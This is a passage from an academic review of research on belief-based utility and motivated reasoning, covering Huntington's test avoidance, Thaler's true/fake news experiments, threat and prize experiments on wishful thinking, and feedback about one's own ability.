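| Less demand for that news during a quiz | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Preferring positively skewed clues about a die | Can't explain it | Unlikely | Unlikely |

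Attention could play a part in all five, but it is more an account of when beliefs hurt than a rival explanation. People may also like or dislike the process of finding out. *The Resolution of Uncertainty in the Value and Probability Domains* reports an experiment in which most people uncovered an unknown amount gradually but an unknown probability all at once. Standard theories of timing treat the two alike, so we shouldn't assume that every choice about timing reflects a feeling about the outcome. The preference for positively skewed clues is the best evidence that beliefs have value in themselves, because the two sources differ in very little besides the hopes they produce.

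### Avoiding news and misreading it

None of these choices requires a mistake in reasoning. Someone who turns down the Huntington's test can still judge her risk correctly, and someone who picks the positively skewed source can correctly put her chance at 44% when the more likely clue arrives. Researchers looking for distortion have to study how people interpret evidence they can't refuse.

For people at risk of Huntington's, that evidence is their own symptoms. Examiners in the study looked for signs of the disease in how participants moved. As these signs went from slight to unmistakable, the objective chance of having the gene rose from about 50% to nearly 100%, but untested people's own estimates rose only from about 40% to just over 50%. In the group with the clearest signs, 11% said there was no chance they had it.

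Oster and colleagues explain both the optimism and the lack of testing with a version of Brunnermeier and Parker's model. Let p be a woman's chance of having the gene, Ω what she loses by living as if she were healthy when she isn't, δ the weight she gives to anticipation, and C the cost of the test. If she stays untested, she can believe that she is healthy and enjoy looking forward to a healthy future. The test will take that pleasure away with probability p, an average loss of pδ. It will also save her from the wrong decisions with probability p, an average gain of pΩ. Unless her risk is so high that she would plan for illness anyway, the test is worth

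p(Ω − δ) − C.

If Ω is 0.5, δ is 0.4 and C is 0.04, the test is worth −0.01 to her at a 30% risk, so she refuses it. At a 60% risk it is worth 0.02, so she takes it. This fits the finding that people were more likely to get tested as their symptoms got worse.

Suppose she enjoys anticipation just as much but can't fool herself. At a 30% risk, the test is worth (1 + δ)pΩ − C, or 0.17. That is more than the 0.11 it would be worth to someone with no feelings about the future, because better decisions also give her more to look forward to. So in this model, people avoid the test only because it would end their self-deception. But Henrik avoids evidence without deceiving himself, so there can be other reasons to avoid it.

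Untested people's behaviour gives some support to the self-deception account. Even when their risk was 90% or more, they retired at about the same rate as people who were sure they didn't have the gene, although those with the strongest symptoms showed some sign of retiring earlier. Someone who wasn't deceiving themselves would do this only if planning for illness by mistake were at least nine times as bad as failing to plan for it. Oster and colleagues asked 300 members of the public whether they would rather retire too early or too late, and the answers split evenly.

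However, the disease itself may cause some of the optimism. Klinowski and Paulsen (2013), in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, point out that it damages parts of the brain that people need to notice their own impairments. Patients underestimate their own difficulties but judge other people's abilities accurately. In one study of people who knew they carried the gene, half of those who developed visible symptoms were unaware of them at first. Klinowski and Paulsen add that the people with the clearest signs were the most likely to say they had no chance of carrying the gene. In the model, that answer can never become more common as the risk rises. Such damage can't explain why people without the gene refuse the test, so the Huntington's study is better evidence that people value not knowing than that they misread the evidence.

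The optimism, whatever its cause, might also come before the avoidance. *Subjective functions* (2025) presents a model in which people avoid information when their expectations are too high and seek it when they are too low. In this model, someone who is too optimistic because of an honest mistake would avoid the test, just as a wishful thinker would.

If people avoid news mainly to protect a comforting false belief, they should be especially willing to delay news they can't use, since they lose nothing by waiting. Falk and Zimmermann note that Brunnermeier and Parker's model therefore predicts that people facing a possible shock will choose late news and spend the 12-minute wait believing they are safe. Three quarters of the participants who had no quiz to distract them chose early news. This counts against the model as a general account of why people want or avoid news, but self-deception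 was difficult in this experiment because participants knew the odds, waited only briefly and could see the shock device.

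## Does pleasant news about other people bias judgement?

Optimism about one's own health can have several motives at once, and in Huntington's disease the illness itself may cause some of it. News about strangers provides a simpler test. If pleasantness alone can bias people's reasoning, they should be too ready to trust a report that more children survive leukaemia than they had thought, even though few have a personal stake in the figure.

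Thaler tested this with more than 1,500 people in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, and found no such bias.

### A message that carries no information

Each participant first guesses a number, such as the percentage of children with leukaemia who survive. The guess should be her median, meaning that she thinks the true figure is as likely to be above it as below it. A computer then picks one of two news sources with equal probability: True News, which always sends a true message, or Fake News, which always sends a false one. She sees a message that the figure is higher or lower than her guess and rates the chance that it came from True News.

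Whichever message she gets, she should answer 50%. In 100 cases like hers, she would expect the following.

| | True News | Fake News |
|---|---|---|
| Figure above 70% (50 cases) | 25 "higher" messages | 25 "lower" messages |
| Figure below 70% (50 cases) | 25 "lower" messages | 25 "higher" messages |

Half of the 50 "higher" messages come from True News, and so do half of the 50 "lower" ones. In symbols, let T be True News, F be Fake News and H be a "higher" message. Bayes' rule gives

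P(T | H) = P(H | T)P(T) / [P(H | T)P(T) + P(H | F)P(F)] = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½.

P(H | T) and P(H | F) are both a half, because she thinks the figure is equally likely to be above or below her guess, and True News sends "higher" only when it is above while Fake News sends "higher" only when it is below. The message also should not change her guess, since 25 of the 50 "higher" messages arrive when the figure is above 70% and 25 when it is below.

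If she wants the survival rate to be high, and the wish multiplies her odds that it is above 70% by 1.22, she will rate a "higher" message as 55% likely to be true and a "lower" one as 45%. Thaler models bias this way in *The Fake News Effect* (2020), where he first used the design to study political news. He adds a term for the bias to the logarithm of the odds, which is equivalent to multiplying the odds.

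The design deals with several of the sceptics' complaints. Unlike Anna and Ben, participants have no reason to trust a message more because it fits a strong opinion, since each person's own guess sets the dividing line. A general habit of trusting sources too much or too little affects good and bad news alike, so Thaler's comparison of the two removes its effect. Participants also earn money for judging the source and have no personal stake in whether it is True News.

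This test works only if the guess is a true median. If the woman actually thinks there is a 60% chance that the figure is above her guess, she should rate a "higher" message as 60% likely to be true and a "lower" one as 40%, even with no motive to favour either. Thaler rewarded participants for stating their medians accurately. He also checked whether they were misstating them on purpose, since someone who guesses 0% can be sure that a "higher" message is true. In the first round, participants had no reason to do this because they didn't know that they would be rating a message. The results were essentially the same as in later rounds.

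### What people trusted

Thaler ran two experiments in 2019 with Americans on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. One included the leukaemia question, and the other covered infant mortality, other people's happiness, global poverty and deaths in armed conflict. The January 2024 version of the paper also includes political questions on which one answer is plainly better news than the other. Thaler had left these out of an earlier version. In total, 1,521 participants rated 5,692 messages.

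On average, participants rated good news as 57.5% likely to be true and bad news as 57.8%. Both figures are too high, as is usual with this design, but almost identical. The gap was also close to zero when Thaler compared each person's ratings of good and bad news. Participants' trust rose much more when a message favoured their political party, or told them that they had done better on the earlier questions than they had guessed.

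| Comparison | Extra trust (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Good news over bad news | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| Party-friendly news over unfriendly news | 5.4 | 1.0 |
| Flattering news about performance over unflattering news | 8.5 | 2.7 |

With a standard error of 0.7, the true effect of good news is probably between −1.6 and 1.2 points. Thaler can therefore rule out an effect even a third as large as the one for politics or performance, which makes this null result much more informative than one from a small sample.

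The political questions allow a direct comparison between the desire for comfort and party loyalty, because the better news sometimes favours one party and sometimes the other. A desire for comfort should incline both Democrats and Republicans to trust a message that there were fewer murders under Obama than they had guessed, whereas party loyalty should incline only Democrats to trust it. Thaler estimated both effects together for 658 participants from the first experiment, and found an effect of 5.4 points for party but only 0.2 points for good news.

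Being biased cost participants almost nothing. Each point was worth about a cent at most, and under the usual quadratic payment rule, rating a message at 60% when 50% is correct loses an average of one point out of 100. Such a small reward for accuracy can't explain why people judged bad news fairly. Nor were they probably fair because distorting the evidence took too much effort, since the same people distorted it in favour of their party in the same task.

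Thaler also tested whether people moved their original guesses in the direction of the message, which a Bayesian would never do. Most did, but no more after good news than after bad. Party-friendly news had a slightly larger effect, which was statistically significant only when Thaler included all the political questions (p = 0.036). This measure is less sensitive than the ratings of truth, so it adds little to the case against the comfort view.

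### An odd result about poverty

On one topic, global poverty, people trusted bad news more than good news. They rated messages that poverty was higher than they had guessed 11 points more trustworthy than messages that it was lower, with a standard error of 3. Thaler suggests that the question also touches on politics and on how people compare themselves with others. An American who learns that global poverty is higher than she thought also learns that she is better off, relative to everyone else, than she thought. But she may also feel more obliged to give money away, and a wish to avoid that would make her less inclined to believe the news.

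The 11-point gap could also have a more mundane explanation. Participants would show it if they thought, on average, that there was a 55.5% chance of the true figure being above their stated guess, because they would then rate "higher" messages at 55.5% and "lower" ones at 44.5%. People may find it hard to state a median for an unfamiliar quantity, particularly if they think it could be very large.

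The party comparison is less vulnerable to this kind of error. If everyone guesses too low on a question, Democrats and Republicans will both trust a "higher" message too readily, but the message will favour only one party. Good news about infant mortality is good for everyone, so Thaler can't make the same check. The errors should partly cancel across topics, because good news means a higher number for survival and a lower one for infant deaths, but with only a handful of non-political topics they may not cancel completely. Leaving out global poverty raises the estimated effect of good news from −0.2 to 0.7 points, which is still small and could easily be due to chance.

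### Could optimists and pessimists cancel out?

An average bias of zero could also result from opposite biases that cancel out. Some people may want to believe that the world is getting better, while others may enjoy having their pessimism confirmed.

Thaler looked for these types in people's original guesses. Someone who has favoured good news for years should hold a rosier view than the facts support, and should also trust new good news too much. The results for party loyalty follow this pattern closely. People whose guesses were too favourable to their party trusted party-friendly messages 7.5 points more than unfriendly ones, but the gap was only 0.4 points among people whose guesses leaned the other way. For performance, the gap was 11.8 points among people who had overrated themselves and 3.1 points among those who had underrated themselves.

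People showed no similar bias towards good news on the non-political topics. They trusted good news 0.7 points less than bad news if they had been too optimistic about the world, and 0.8 points less if they had been too pessimistic. Both gaps could easily be due to chance. Splitting the sample by age, sex, income, religion or party did not reveal a group of optimists or pessimists either.

This makes hidden types less likely, but it is a weaker test for leukaemia than for politics. Partisans have had years of arguments in which to bend their beliefs, but few people have thought much about infant mortality, and a natural optimist may have picked up a wrong figure from an alarming headline. On questions with a good and a bad answer, 54.6% of guesses were gloomier than the truth, while 60.1% of political guesses were too favourable to the participant's party. If the first guess reflects ignorance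 more than wishes, it is a poor guide to what the person wants to believe.

### Do people enjoy news that doesn't bias them?

Thaler's conclusion that belief-based utility isn't sufficient to distort inference holds only if people care about the news.

To check, he ran two surveys with new participants in January 2020. He gave one group of 303 people a definition of motivated reasoning and asked which way they thought most people's reasoning would lean. He asked the other group, of 167, which beliefs would make people happier.

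| Topic | Expected bias towards it | Expected bias against it | Expected neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good news about the world | 36% | 30% | 34% |
| News that favours one's party | 65% | 16% | 18% |
| Flattering news about performance | 56% | 18% | 26% |

In the happiness survey, 69% thought good news about the world would make people happier, and only 10% thought bad news would. The answers for politics and performance were similar. People who expected both party-friendly and flattering news to make people happier were 48 percentage points more likely than others to expect the same of good news about the world. But people who expected bias about both politics and performance were only one point more likely to expect bias towards good news about the world. Thaler takes this as evidence that people find all three kinds of news pleasant but have a motive to distort only news about politics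 and performance.

The happiness survey is the weakest part of the argument. Respondents predicted other people's feelings, and nobody measured how the participants in the experiments felt when they read the messages. The survey also asked which news would make people happier, but not by how much. A respondent who imagines slight satisfaction at the news about leukaemia and strong pride at the news about a test score would give the same answer to both questions. Equal percentages therefore don't show that the pleasures are equally strong, and the comfort view predicts more bias where the pleasure is stronger.

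The survey about bias is also weak evidence. Most Americans have heard that partisans twist the facts, so naturally they expect it of them. They have probably never wondered whether people do the same with facts about infant mortality. They may also fail to notice when comfort biases them, as Cusimano and Lombrozo's results suggest.

A better test would measure the participants' own feelings and see whether those who care most show any bias. If they showed none, Thaler's conclusion would be much better supported.

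### Do people care enough about strangers?

Psychological evidence suggests that feelings about a stranger can affect judgement when the stranger is a particular person. *Concern for Others Leads to Vicarious Optimism* (Kappes, Faber and colleagues, 2018) used the method of Sharot, Korn and Dolan's misfortune experiment but asked about misfortunes happening to someone else. Participants again revised their estimates after seeing the average for someone similar.

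In the first study, 68 people responded more to good news than to bad, and the difference was about as large when the news was about a friend as when it was about themselves. But the friend had to be the same age, sex and ethnicity as the participant, so the figures were also news about the participant's own risks.

Later studies used strangers. In one experiment with 470 people, some saw a woman's name, photograph, age and nationality, while the rest saw only her age and nationality. About 70% of those who saw her name and photograph learned more from good news than from bad, compared with 59% of the others. In another experiment, 285 people read about a stranger who would give up all of his £20 to spare someone else ten painful electric shocks, and one who would give up only £1.96. When the stranger was generous, participants revised their first estimate by 0.26 percentage points more after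 good news than after bad for each extra point of error in that estimate. The difference was only 0.07 points when he was stingy.

The difference between the two strangers can't be explained by a statistical artefact that affected both equally, but it may still have an unmotivated explanation. Kappes and colleagues told participants that the strangers were equally healthy and intelligent, but people may still expect a generous man to have fewer enemies or a happier marriage. If so, they have a reason to discount an average that looks like bad news for him, as Ruth and Sam did.

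In a further study, participants who responded more to good news about a stranger gave almost three times as much of a $1 bonus to a cancer charity as those who responded more to bad news. This fits the idea that concern drives the bias. However, the study had only 76 participants, and about half of them showed no optimism for the stranger.

Kappes and colleagues would not expect much bias in Thaler's experiments, because people feel little concern for anonymous groups. An earlier study supports their view. In *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk*, Garrett and Sharot (2014) asked 32 people to estimate their own risk of 80 misfortunes and the average person's risk. They then showed participants the true averages and asked for new estimates of both.

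Participants favoured good news about themselves, whether Garrett and Sharot defined good news by people's estimates for themselves or by their estimates for the population. Participants also seemed to favour good news about the population before Garrett and Sharot adjusted for differences in the starting estimates. One such difference was that participants had overestimated the population's risks more often than they underestimated them, so they received more good news than bad. After the adjustment, the bias about the population disappeared when good news was defined by estimates for the population. It remained when good news was defined by people's estimates for themselves, but that definition mixes in what participants had just learned about their own prospects. With 32 participants, the study couldn't rule out a modest bias about the population, but Thaler's much larger sample also provides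 evidence against one.

These results leave two interpretations of Thaler's null result. People may enjoy good news about strangers without letting it affect their judgement, as Thaler believes, or they may not enjoy it enough for any effect to show. Researchers could test this by keeping his messages and asking all participants about the same group of patients, but showing only some of them the patients' names and faces. If those participants trusted good news more than the others did, the null result would be due more to weak feelings about strangers than to pleasure having no effect on judgement.

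### Does it matter whose future it is, and when the truth comes out?

Thaler told participants at the start that they would see the correct answers at the end, to keep opportunities for self-deception similar across topics. This may have especially weakened any motive to believe comforting things, because a hopeful belief about leukaemia would have been pleasant for only a few minutes and might have ended in disappointment.

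But participants would also see the answers about politics and performance, and those topics still produced bias. A defender of the comfort view has to argue that the final page removes more of the motive for news about other people than for those topics. That is possible, since a partisan may get some satisfaction from refusing to concede even if she expects to be proved wrong. *Motivated beliefs and anticipation of uncertainty resolution* notes that psychologists mostly ask about events whose outcome lies far in the future, while participants in economists' experiments may expect to learn the truth before they leave. Kappes and colleagues' participants never found out what happened to the strangers, which could be another reason they showed more optimism than Thaler's did.

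The performance result also limits what Thaler can conclude about belief-based utility in general, because ego utility could have produced it. In the first version of the paper, he acknowledged that belief-based utility tied to self-image might still drive bias. His evidence is therefore strongest against the claim that people favour any conclusion that would make them happier, even one about people they will never meet.

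The desire for comfort may still bias people's beliefs about their own future, which Thaler didn't test. *Motivated Reasoning and the Political Economy of Climate Change Inaction* (2024), for instance, models voters who misread the evidence on climate change because they want to feel better about their own future. Thaler's result casts doubt on this explanation if voters think the damage will fall mainly on strangers, but not if they fear for their own homes.

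## Do threats and prizes to oneself bias judgement?

Most people care more about a threat to themselves than about a stranger's chances, so news about their own future is a fairer test of whether they distort evidence for comfort. When the outcome is an electric shock or a cash prize, they have no self-image to protect and nobody to persuade, so people who overestimate the chance of the better outcome probably do so for comfort. Several experiments have found this bias with threats. Results for prizes are mixed, and most of the effects are small.

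### Judging a pattern under threat

Engelmann and colleagues ran five experiments with 1,714 people. In the first, 60 people in Amsterdam saw a striped patch flash on a screen for 0.15 seconds, then said whether the stripes tilted left or right. Before each trial, they learned which tilt was dangerous. If the stripes tilted that way, people had a one-in-three chance of an electric shock on the wrist within eight seconds of answering. Otherwise, they were safe. The researchers adjusted the shock for each person until they rated its pain 7 to 9 out of 10.

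A participant's answer could not affect the shock, which depended only on the actual tilt and a random draw, but she could win money for answering correctly. Suppose she is 60% sure that she saw the dangerous tilt. If she convinces herself that she saw the safe one, she will wait more calmly, but her chance of answering correctly will fall from 60% to 40%.

Engelmann and colleagues measured wishful thinking as accuracy on safe patterns minus accuracy on dangerous ones. They kept changing which pattern was dangerous so that a habit of answering "left" would not affect the result. Someone who always named the safe pattern would score 100, and an unbiased person would score 0. The other experiments took place online, and participants lost money instead of receiving shocks. They started with a sum of money, and in the second experiment they saw an animation of an exploding bag of money with each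 loss.

| Experiment | People | Task | Threat | Accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Tilt of one patch | Electric shock | 4.1 |
| 2 | 221 | Tilt of one patch | Losing £0.10 or £5 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 426 | General tilt of eight patches | Losing £1 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 407 | Majority colour of 100 dots | Losing £1 | 8.5 |
| 5, losses | 300 | Tilt of one patch | Losing £0.50 | 14 |
| 5, gains | 300 | Tilt of one patch | Missing a gain of £0.50 | −5 |

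Across the first four experiments, people correctly identified 78.1% of safe patterns and 69.8% of dangerous ones. Guessing would give 50%, so the threat reduced their accuracy above chance by almost a third.

The gap was wider for harder patterns in all four experiments. With shocks, it was about 2 points for the clearest tilts and 8 for the faintest. The belief-choice formula predicts this if unclear evidence is easier to distort. It could also happen if people distorted all the evidence equally, because an answer changes only when a belief crosses 50%, and beliefs about faint tilts start closer to 50%. But in the first experiment people also reported their confidence, which showed much the same pattern as their answers.

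People differed consistently in how biased they were. Their bias in one half of the trials correlated at about 0.5 with their bias in the other half, and some people leaned towards the dangerous pattern. People who said they usually prepare for the worst were less biased, as expected if fear of disappointment works against hope, but this link was statistically significant only after Engelmann and colleagues excluded participants who had found the instructions difficult.

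### Other explanations for the gap

Some participants may have felt that naming the safe pattern would keep them safe. Engelmann and colleagues asked people in experiments 2 to 4 what had determined their losses, and 81% correctly said that it was the pattern, not their answers. The average gap was 8.3 points for this group and 9.7 for the rest, but the difference could easily be due to chance. This doesn't fully rule out superstition, because someone can know that her answer has no effect and still feel superstitious about it.

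Two results count against another explanation, that fear made people careless. First, the gap in accuracy between dangerous and safe patterns was smallest when the patterns were clear. If fear made people careless, the gap should have been largest there, because people were then surest that they were in danger. Second, people were better at recognizing safe patterns when the alternative was a loss, whereas carelessness should never improve accuracy. In experiments 2 and 4, some trials carried no threat, and accuracy on these was higher than on the dangerous patterns but lower than on the safe ones. This makes sense if people were leaning towards the safe answer.

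The gap could also have arisen without any motive. In the first four experiments, dangerous patterns led to a shock or loss only a third of the time, so people who judged by what happened to them might have concluded that dangerous patterns were rare. But in the fifth experiment, every dangerous pattern cost 50p, and the gap was still 14 points.

The hardest objection to answer is that people may have reported the safe pattern without believing they had seen it. Seybert and Bloomfield distinguish wishful thinking from wishful betting, which is betting too heavily on a desirable event. They describe the earlier evidence as strong for wishful betting but weak for wishful thinking. Their two experiments showed that wishful betting can lead to wishful thinking in a market. Other traders took the wishful bets as a sign of better news than the bettors had, and became too optimistic themselves.

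People in the first experiment won money for accurately reporting their confidence. On average, they put the chance that they had seen the dangerous tilt at 48.6%, when the true rate was 50%, a small but statistically significant difference. If people had merely perceived safe tilts better than dangerous ones, and had allowed for this, their average would have been 50%.

The bias also persisted when a correct answer could win people £8 instead of 10p, although they took longer to answer and reported concentrating harder. This makes it more likely that they believed what they said, because one would expect people who were saying something soothing that they did not believe to stop when the reward for accuracy was much larger.

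### When the outcome is a prize

People can look forward to a gain as well as dread a loss, so if they generally prefer pleasant expectations, this should bias their judgement in both cases. The fifth experiment compared gains with losses. One group started with £16 and lost 50p whenever one of the patterns appeared, while the other started with nothing and gained 50p whenever one appeared. Both groups did 32 trials and could expect to finish with £8.

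The first group showed the usual bias towards the better outcome. The second was about five points more accurate on patterns that brought no gain, so it leaned slightly towards the worse outcome. Engelmann and colleagues suspect that some people were hedging. Someone who reports seeing a pattern that brings no gain may win the accuracy bonus when she misses the 50p. People who described themselves as risk-loving have less reason to hedge, and their pessimism was small and not statistically significant, but they showed no wishful thinking about gains either.

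An earlier experiment did find wishful thinking about a prize. In *Wishful Thinking* (2011), which shares its title with Caplin and Leahy's paper, Guy Mayraz showed 145 Oxford students charts of past prices, described as wheat prices, and asked them to predict a later one. "Farmers" earned more if the later price was high, and "Bakers" if it was low. For most participants, each £1,000 difference in the price changed their earnings by £1, and they could also earn a bonus for an accurate prediction.

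Farmers predicted prices £452 higher than Bakers did, on a scale from £4,000 to £16,000. The gap was £635 for the six charts that left people least confident and £269 for the other six. These figures leave out 13 students who admitted deliberately giving a higher or lower number than their best guess. Including them reduces the overall gap to £390. Hedging would also narrow the gap, because a cautious Farmer would predict a lower price to win the bonus when prices are low.

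Mayraz considered whether students thought the task impossible and just named the price they wanted. Students with little confidence in their predictions should be the most likely to do this, but the gap was £628 among the more confident half and £276 among the less confident half. This difference falls just short of conventional significance, so it is only modest evidence that students believed their predictions.

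Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez (2022), in *Farmers and Bakers*, ran a modified version with 181 people online and found the reverse. Bakers predicted prices $427 higher than Farmers did, so both groups leaned towards the outcome that was worse for them. Farmers predicted prices $238 lower than a neutral group with no role, and Bakers predicted prices $189 higher. Only Farmers with a high tolerance for risk were optimistic.

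This is a weak replication, because the stakes differed as well as the charts. Huseynov and colleagues describe paying participants $8 for taking part and $10 for an accurate prediction, but mention no payment for the wheat profits. If those profits were imaginary, participants had little reason to hope for any particular price. They also had little reason to be careful, since earning the $10 required a prediction within $50 of the right answer, on a scale from $500 to $16,000. But the result shows that the original finding does not carry over easily to similar tasks.

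In a separate experiment, Huseynov and colleagues asked cattle producers to predict the market prices of bulls from videos. The producers were too optimistic when they saw only the videos, but not when they also saw standard measures of each bull's breeding value. This fits Mayraz's finding that people are more biased when the evidence leaves them more uncertain.

In *Belief updating*, Barron (2021) told 222 people in London and Berlin that a computer had chosen one of two urns. One urn held five blue balls and three red, and the other held three blue and five red. Participants knew the chance that the computer had chosen the mostly blue urn, which varied from one in six to five in six. They then saw five balls drawn from the chosen urn, with each ball put back before the next draw, and after each draw they stated how likely it was that the urn was the mostly blue one. Someone who starts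 at 50% should move to 62.5% after a blue ball or 37.5% after a red one.

Two groups received £10 if the urn was the mostly blue one and 10p if it was not, so for them a blue ball was good news. A third group received 10p in either case. All three groups responded to the balls in much the same way, and on average they stayed close to the Bayesian benchmark. Barron also compared people's beliefs after a single ball. Some comparisons were between people who had the same information but different stakes, and others were between people who had seen equally informative good and bad news. None of these 45 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. He also found no sizeable subgroup that favoured good news.

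Hedging could have hidden some optimism, since a cautious person would understate her chance of getting the £10. Barron therefore gave the two £10 groups the same payments but described them differently. One group saw a table that combined the prize with the reward for accuracy, which made the chance to hedge obvious, while the other saw only the reward for accuracy. The first group did state lower probabilities. He then asked everyone to report probabilities they already knew, such as a 75% chance, and used their errors to correct their other answers. This made the two groups' beliefs similar. He found no favouritism towards good news, with or without the correction.

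Qiao (2026), in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, also used balls, but gave people two ways to interpret each one. The computer secretly chose cart A or B, and urn X or Y in that cart. In one of the nine problems, all four urns were equally likely to be chosen, and they held these shares of purple balls:

| | Urn X | Urn Y | Chance of X after a purple ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart A | 70% | 25% | 74% |
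| Cart B | 35% | 85% | 29% |

Purple balls are more common in cart B, so a purple ball makes cart B slightly more likely than cart A, at 56%. Someone who weighs both carts should put the chance of urn X at 49%. Someone who simply assumes the ball came from cart B, the better fit, will say 29%. But if she wants the answer to be X, a small bias may be enough to make her assume cart A instead, and she will then say 74%.

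The 193 students did 27 rounds in which both urns paid the same and 27 in which X paid about 13 cents more than Y. When X paid more, they rated it 1.7 percentage points more likely on average. Qiao classified the students by their answers in the equal-payment rounds. Among the 132 who seemed to weigh both carts, the rating of X rose by only 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. Among the 33 who seemed to pick one cart, it rose by 8.4 points.

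The 8.4 figure may be too high. In most of the problems, the better-fitting cart made X less likely, so some people may have ended up in the smaller group because they happened to give low answers when the payments were equal. Their answers would then tend to rise in the other rounds regardless of the payments. With 27 answers from each person, this probably explains only part of the difference, and it does not affect the overall figure of 1.7 points. Hedging would have made the measured effect smaller.

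The 1.7-point effect is not directly comparable to the accuracy gaps in the shock and loss experiments, because those gaps count the bias twice, as errors on dangerous patterns and as extra correct answers on safe ones. The closest comparison is the first experiment, where the threat of a shock moved people's stated beliefs by 1.4 points. Engelmann and colleagues found larger effects for losses, but those experiments recorded only which pattern people chose.

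Ambiguity explains some of the differences between the prize studies. Barron's participants knew the exact odds and showed no bias, whereas Qiao's had two interpretations to choose from and showed a little bias. Mayraz's students, who had to guess where a price would go, were more biased when they were less sure. But ambiguity does not explain why Huseynov and colleagues found the opposite with similar charts, or why people who judged the same striped patches were biased about losses but not gains. The prizes were also mostly small, as Barron acknowledges of his £10, although he notes that Coutts found no effect of stakes even at $80.

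### Do people weigh the threat against the cost?

In the belief-choice formula, b = p + a/(M + 2c), a threat lowers someone's belief that she saw a dangerous pattern by a/(M + 2c), and raises her belief that she saw a safe one by the same amount. The gap between the two should therefore be

2a/(M + 2c).

It should widen as the threat gets worse, because *a* rises, and narrow as the reward for accuracy, M, rises. Neither happened reliably.

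In experiment 2, Engelmann and colleagues compared losses of 10p with losses of £5. If *a* were proportional to the money, the gap would have been 50 times as wide for the larger loss. It was only 2.7 points wider, which could be due to chance.

The formula does better if *a* depends on how anxious people feel. Average anxiety rose from 3.4 to 4.2 on a 1-to-5 scale. If 1 means no anxiety, that is an increase of about a third, which would widen a gap of 15 points to 20. The experiment was not precise enough to rule out a widening of that size.

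However, reported anxiety does not explain the difference between gains and losses. In experiment 5, anxiety averaged 2.9 in the group that faced gains and 3.3 in the group that faced losses. This difference is smaller than the one between the 10p and £5 losses, but the accuracy gap differed by 19 points between the gain and loss groups. Either a five-point scale measures anxiety poorly, or losses affect judgement partly through something else. Anxiety is also weakly related to the accuracy gap across individuals. In experiments 2 and 4, people who reported one more point of anxiety had a gap about 1.6 points wider.

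Rewards for accuracy made even less difference. When Mayraz raised the maximum bonus from £1 to £2 and then £5, the difference between Farmers and Bakers went from £298 to £569 and then £645, although the increase could be due to chance. He compared this with what Brunnermeier and Parker's model predicts. Let κ be how much a person's income depends on the price, σ² the variance of her beliefs about it, α the size of the accuracy bonus, and η the weight she gives to anticipation. Her prediction should then shift by

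[η/(1 − η)] × κσ²/α.

Five times the bonus should mean a fifth of the bias, and the data reject this (p = 0.014).

Engelmann and colleagues raised the reward from €1 to €20 in experiment 1, from 10p to £8 in experiment 2, and from 5p to £10 in experiments 3 and 4. None of the four showed a statistically significant fall in bias overall. In experiment 2, the estimates make a fall of more than about 4.5 points out of 16.5 unlikely. The formula fits this result only if mental strain limits distortion much more than money does, with 2c at least two and a half times the higher reward. That is possible, but the formula would then be of little use for predicting when paying people will make them more accurate.

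The bias cost people money. Experiment 2 also included trials without any threat, and when £8 was at stake, people correctly identified 71% of the patterns in those trials but only 60% of the dangerous ones. The difference of 10.9 points cost them 87p on average, or about ten minutes' pay on the website where they were working. They recovered some of this on safe patterns, where leaning towards the safe answer made them right more often, but they could not have known in advance which patterns were safe.

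Rewards did help some people in experiment 4, where participants had up to 40 seconds to decide whether most of the dots were red or blue, and could count them. The larger reward reduced the bias among the 38% who said they sometimes counted, but not among the 53% who never did. The 9% who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed no significant bias at either reward. Participants chose for themselves whether to count, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, it makes sense that a larger reward would help people who can count the dots and not people judging a patch that has already vanished.

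Other studies have found mixed effects of rewards. Engelmann and colleagues cite one in which football fans remained too optimistic about their team even when they could earn up to $50 for accuracy, and another in which rewards made people's memories less self-serving. Remembering, like counting dots, may be a task people can do better when they try.

Engelmann and colleagues therefore suggest a different model, in which people can distort their beliefs freely up to some limit, but not beyond it. Suppose a pattern is faint enough that a participant can distort her belief by up to ten points. If she is frightened, she will use all ten whether she could lose 10p or £5, and whether the reward is 5p or £10. If she looks harder and sees the pattern more clearly, the limit falls. This model fits the first four experiments better than the original formula, partly because the researchers designed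 it to fit them.

Mayraz (2008), in *Priors and Desires*, had already proposed a model in which people do not weigh up the costs of distortion. What they stand to gain or lose shifts their beliefs directly, much as in Caplin and Leahy's model, where wishful thinking multiplies the odds of the better outcome. For the wheat prices, the shift is

ψκσ²,

where ψ is how optimistic the person is by temperament. The accuracy bonus does not appear, so the model correctly predicts that raising it will have no effect. It also predicts more bias when people are less certain. But because the shift is proportional to κ, a loss 50 times as large should have had a much greater effect than it did in experiment 2.

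Neither alternative explains why people who stood to gain 50p judged the patterns so differently from people who stood to lose it. Assuming that dread distorts beliefs more than hope does could explain the difference, and the results of experiment 5 support that assumption. But the theory would then make only the narrower claim that people lean away from frightening beliefs, rather than towards any belief that is pleasant to hold.

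## Does bias grow when the news is about one's own ability?

The people in *Belief updating* interpreted coloured balls with little bias, even when a blue one brought them closer to £10. People seem to be more biased when the news is about their own ability. In Thaler's experiment, participants trusted good news about their performance on earlier questions 8.5 percentage points more than bad news.

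If ego relevance explains the bias, people should distort feedback on their own ability more than equally informative news about other things. Results from early experiments conflicted even on the direction of the bias, and in one experiment people made the same errors when judging dice. Two later experiments varied only the motive, and both found a bias towards good news.

### Conflicting results

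In *Managing Self-Confidence*, 656 undergraduates took an IQ test and then estimated their chances of having scored in the top half. They then got a series of messages about whether they had, each with a 75% chance of being correct, and revised their estimates after each one. They responded too little to all the messages, but especially to the bad ones. Some of them later did the same task on behalf of a robot, and both errors shrank.

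Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, gave people news about their intelligence and their looks. After good news, people followed Bayes' rule fairly closely. After bad news, they paid too little attention to how strong the evidence was, and their responses were much harder to predict. In a neutral task, people responded the same way whether the news was high or low.

Ertaç (2011), in *Does self-relevance affect information processing?*, compared how people responded to feedback on their own performance and to a purely statistical problem with the same logical structure. Her participants showed the opposite bias, giving bad news about themselves more weight than good news.

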